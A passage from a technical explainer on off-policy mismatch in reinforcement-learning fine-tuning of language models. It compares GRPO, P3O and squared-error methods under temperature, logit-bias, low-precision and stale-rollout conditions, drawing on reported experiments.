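| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| After one round | 84% | 66% | 88% |
| After two rounds | 94% | 61% | 95% |

A fixed logit bias creates the same loop, because the sampler keeps adding it to whatever the model has learned. Computing the bias exactly for a target probability avoids the loop, since the bias shrinks to zero as the model reaches the target. The shortcut in Guided-RLVR only weakens the loop, because its bias stays positive even when the model's probability is above the target.

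The experiment doesn't prove that the mismatch caused the failures, because temperature also changes which answers the model produces and how many pass the filter. Zhao and colleagues didn't test importance weights or a loss with the same temperature as the sampler. Their stable runs were also slightly off-policy, because the sampler used a top-p cut-off of 0.95 that their training formula doesn't include. A small mismatch evidently doesn't always ruin training, even with this loss.

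*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with P3O, a method that adjusts its updates to the mismatch it measures in each batch. In the paper's temperature tests, neither method could detect the mismatch, because the sampler recorded log-probabilities before applying the temperature and the training program also left the temperature out. Similarly, vLLM by default records log-probabilities before applying a logit bias.

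On Qwen3-4B-Thinking at a temperature of 1.2, GRPO and P3O both reached a reward of about 0.69. GRPO's reward then fell from 0.567 to 0.199 within two steps and ended at 0.089, while P3O's stayed at 0.56 or higher until its last step. At a temperature of 0.6, both methods collapsed. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both also collapsed at 0.6, but neither did at 1.2.

Each configuration ran only once, but the low-temperature failures match those of Zhao and colleagues. P3O's better result at temperature 1.2 cannot come from correcting for the temperature, because its ratios didn't include the temperature. With a strong logit bias and default log-probabilities, P3O would also fail to correct for the bias.

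### Low-precision rollouts and a measured correction

P3O can measure the mismatch if the program records the probabilities the sampler used. Fakoor and colleagues tested this by generating rollouts with a copy of the model stored in FP8, an 8-bit number format that can speed up generation, and training a copy in BF16, a more precise 16-bit format. The two copies give slightly different probabilities at every token, even when the rollouts are fresh.

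For each batch, P3O computes every token's probability under the trained policy divided by its recorded probability under the sampling policy. It then computes the effective sample size of these ratios as a share of the number of tokens, which gives a number e between 0 and 1. The method uses e in two ways:

- It caps each token's weight at e.
- It adds a penalty, with strength 1 − e, for moving away from the sampling policy.

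If all the ratios are 1, e is also 1, the penalty disappears, and the update is the same as in GRPO. In this test, GRPO used the same recorded probabilities but applied its usual clipping, with limits of 0.6 and 1.4.

The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-8B-Base on two sets of competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 7.7% | 22.8% |
| GRPO, iteration 15 | 15.4% | 49.9% |
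| GRPO, iteration 30 | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| P3O, iteration 15 | 15.8% | 47.8% |
| P3O, iteration 30 | 17.3% | 52.9% |

P3O and GRPO were level halfway through training, but GRPO then collapsed, so P3O's advantage was stability rather than faster learning. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, neither method degraded and GRPO ended slightly ahead, which suggests that some mismatches need no special treatment.

P3O does not work well for a deliberate bias. Suppose the sampler boosts a connective from 1% to 50% at one token position in 100, and the ratios at the other positions are 1. At the boosted position, the ratio is again 0.02 for the connective and 1.98 for the alternatives. Over the whole batch, e is 0.99, so the cap cuts the weight of the alternatives from 1.98 to 0.99, and the penalty's strength is only about 0.01.

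But that penalty also pushes up the connective's probability, even when the connective gets no reward. In the version Fakoor and colleagues use, the gradient contains 1 divided by the ratio, so, as they note, it grows without limit as the ratio approaches zero. For the connective, 1 divided by the ratio is 50. Even at a strength of 0.01, the penalty pushes the connective's log-probability up by about 0.47 each time it appears, while a reward with an advantage of 1 pushes it up by only 0.02. In the earlier example with two actions, the penalty alone would give an average push of 0.23, close to the 0.25 from ignoring the bias.

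This happens because P3O keeps the trained model close to the sampling policy. That is reasonable when the sampler is a low-precision or slightly older copy of the model. But when the connective's logit has been deliberately boosted, P3O keeps the model close to a policy that produces the connective half the time.

In a separate test, Fakoor and colleagues compared P3O with a form of GRPO, using rollouts up to ten model versions old. In the runs with one update per iteration, this form of GRPO reduces to importance weights capped at 5. The capped weights did better in the middle of training, but P3O finished with a higher reward, 0.607 against 0.510. If a bias only promotes rare words to 50%, the weights for the boosted connective and its alternatives would stay below the cap, so the capped method would amount to full per-token correction.

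### Training on old rollouts without weights

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, study methods that use old rollouts and deliberately omit importance weights. These methods reduce the squared error

(β × log(π(y) / s(y)) − A(y))²,

where π is the trained policy, s is the policy that sampled the text y, and A(y) is the text's advantage. The constant β sets how strongly the method resists moving away from s. A text with a positive advantage should become more likely than it was under s, and one with a negative advantage less likely.

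The baseline inside A(y) matters more here than in ordinary policy gradients. Suppose one of four answers is right and β is 0.01. OAPL, an earlier method, uses a baseline of β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), which is 0.986. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.014 and each wrong one gets −0.986, so the average advantage is −0.74. Sakhi and colleagues instead subtract the mean reward and add β. The right answer then gets 0.76 and each wrong one gets −0.24, so the average advantage is 0.01.

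They derive how these choices affect the policy that training aims for. If ρ is a text's probability under that policy divided by its probability under s, then

log ρ + τ × ρ = A / β,

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If τ is zero, the result is an exponential tilt of s. A positive τ restrains large changes. For example, with A/β = 5, ρ is 148 at τ = 0 but only 3.7 at τ = 1. Sakhi and colleagues prove that their baseline guarantees a τ of at least 1, while OAPL's original baseline gives a τ of zero or below, which can make the target more extreme than the exponential tilt.

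One paper compared its own baseline with OAPL's on Qwen3-8B, using rollouts that were 32, 128 or 256 update steps old. Its version stayed stable as the rollouts got older and when β was small. OAPL became unstable in both cases. Its rewards fell, and its entropy either collapsed or rose uncontrollably. Neither version used importance weights, so the experiment shows that training without them can be stable, but not that it works better than training with a correction.

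Zhao and colleagues had less success with old data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fixed batches, each with as many questions as 50 ordinary training steps use. Answers became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially. Their loss had no baseline and no penalty for moving away from the sampling policy, which may explain the difference, but the models and goals also differed.

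When the bias is deliberate, the result of the squared-error method depends on which probabilities the program uses for s(y). Suppose all texts earn the same reward. If s is the biased model q, the method trains the model to match q, so a connective boosted from 1% to 50% ends up at 50% even though it doesn't increase the reward. If s(y) is the base probability p(y), the model doesn't change.

Using p(y) would allow training on biased rollouts without weighting the texts in the loss. In principle, the squared error has the same optimum for any sampler that covers all texts, as long as the baseline makes the target probabilities add up to one. That baseline is a single number per prompt, an average over the base model's texts, so a program would have to estimate it from unbiased rollouts or by reweighting the biased ones. Sakhi and colleagues tested only rollouts from old versions of the same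 model, not rollouts with a strong logit bias.
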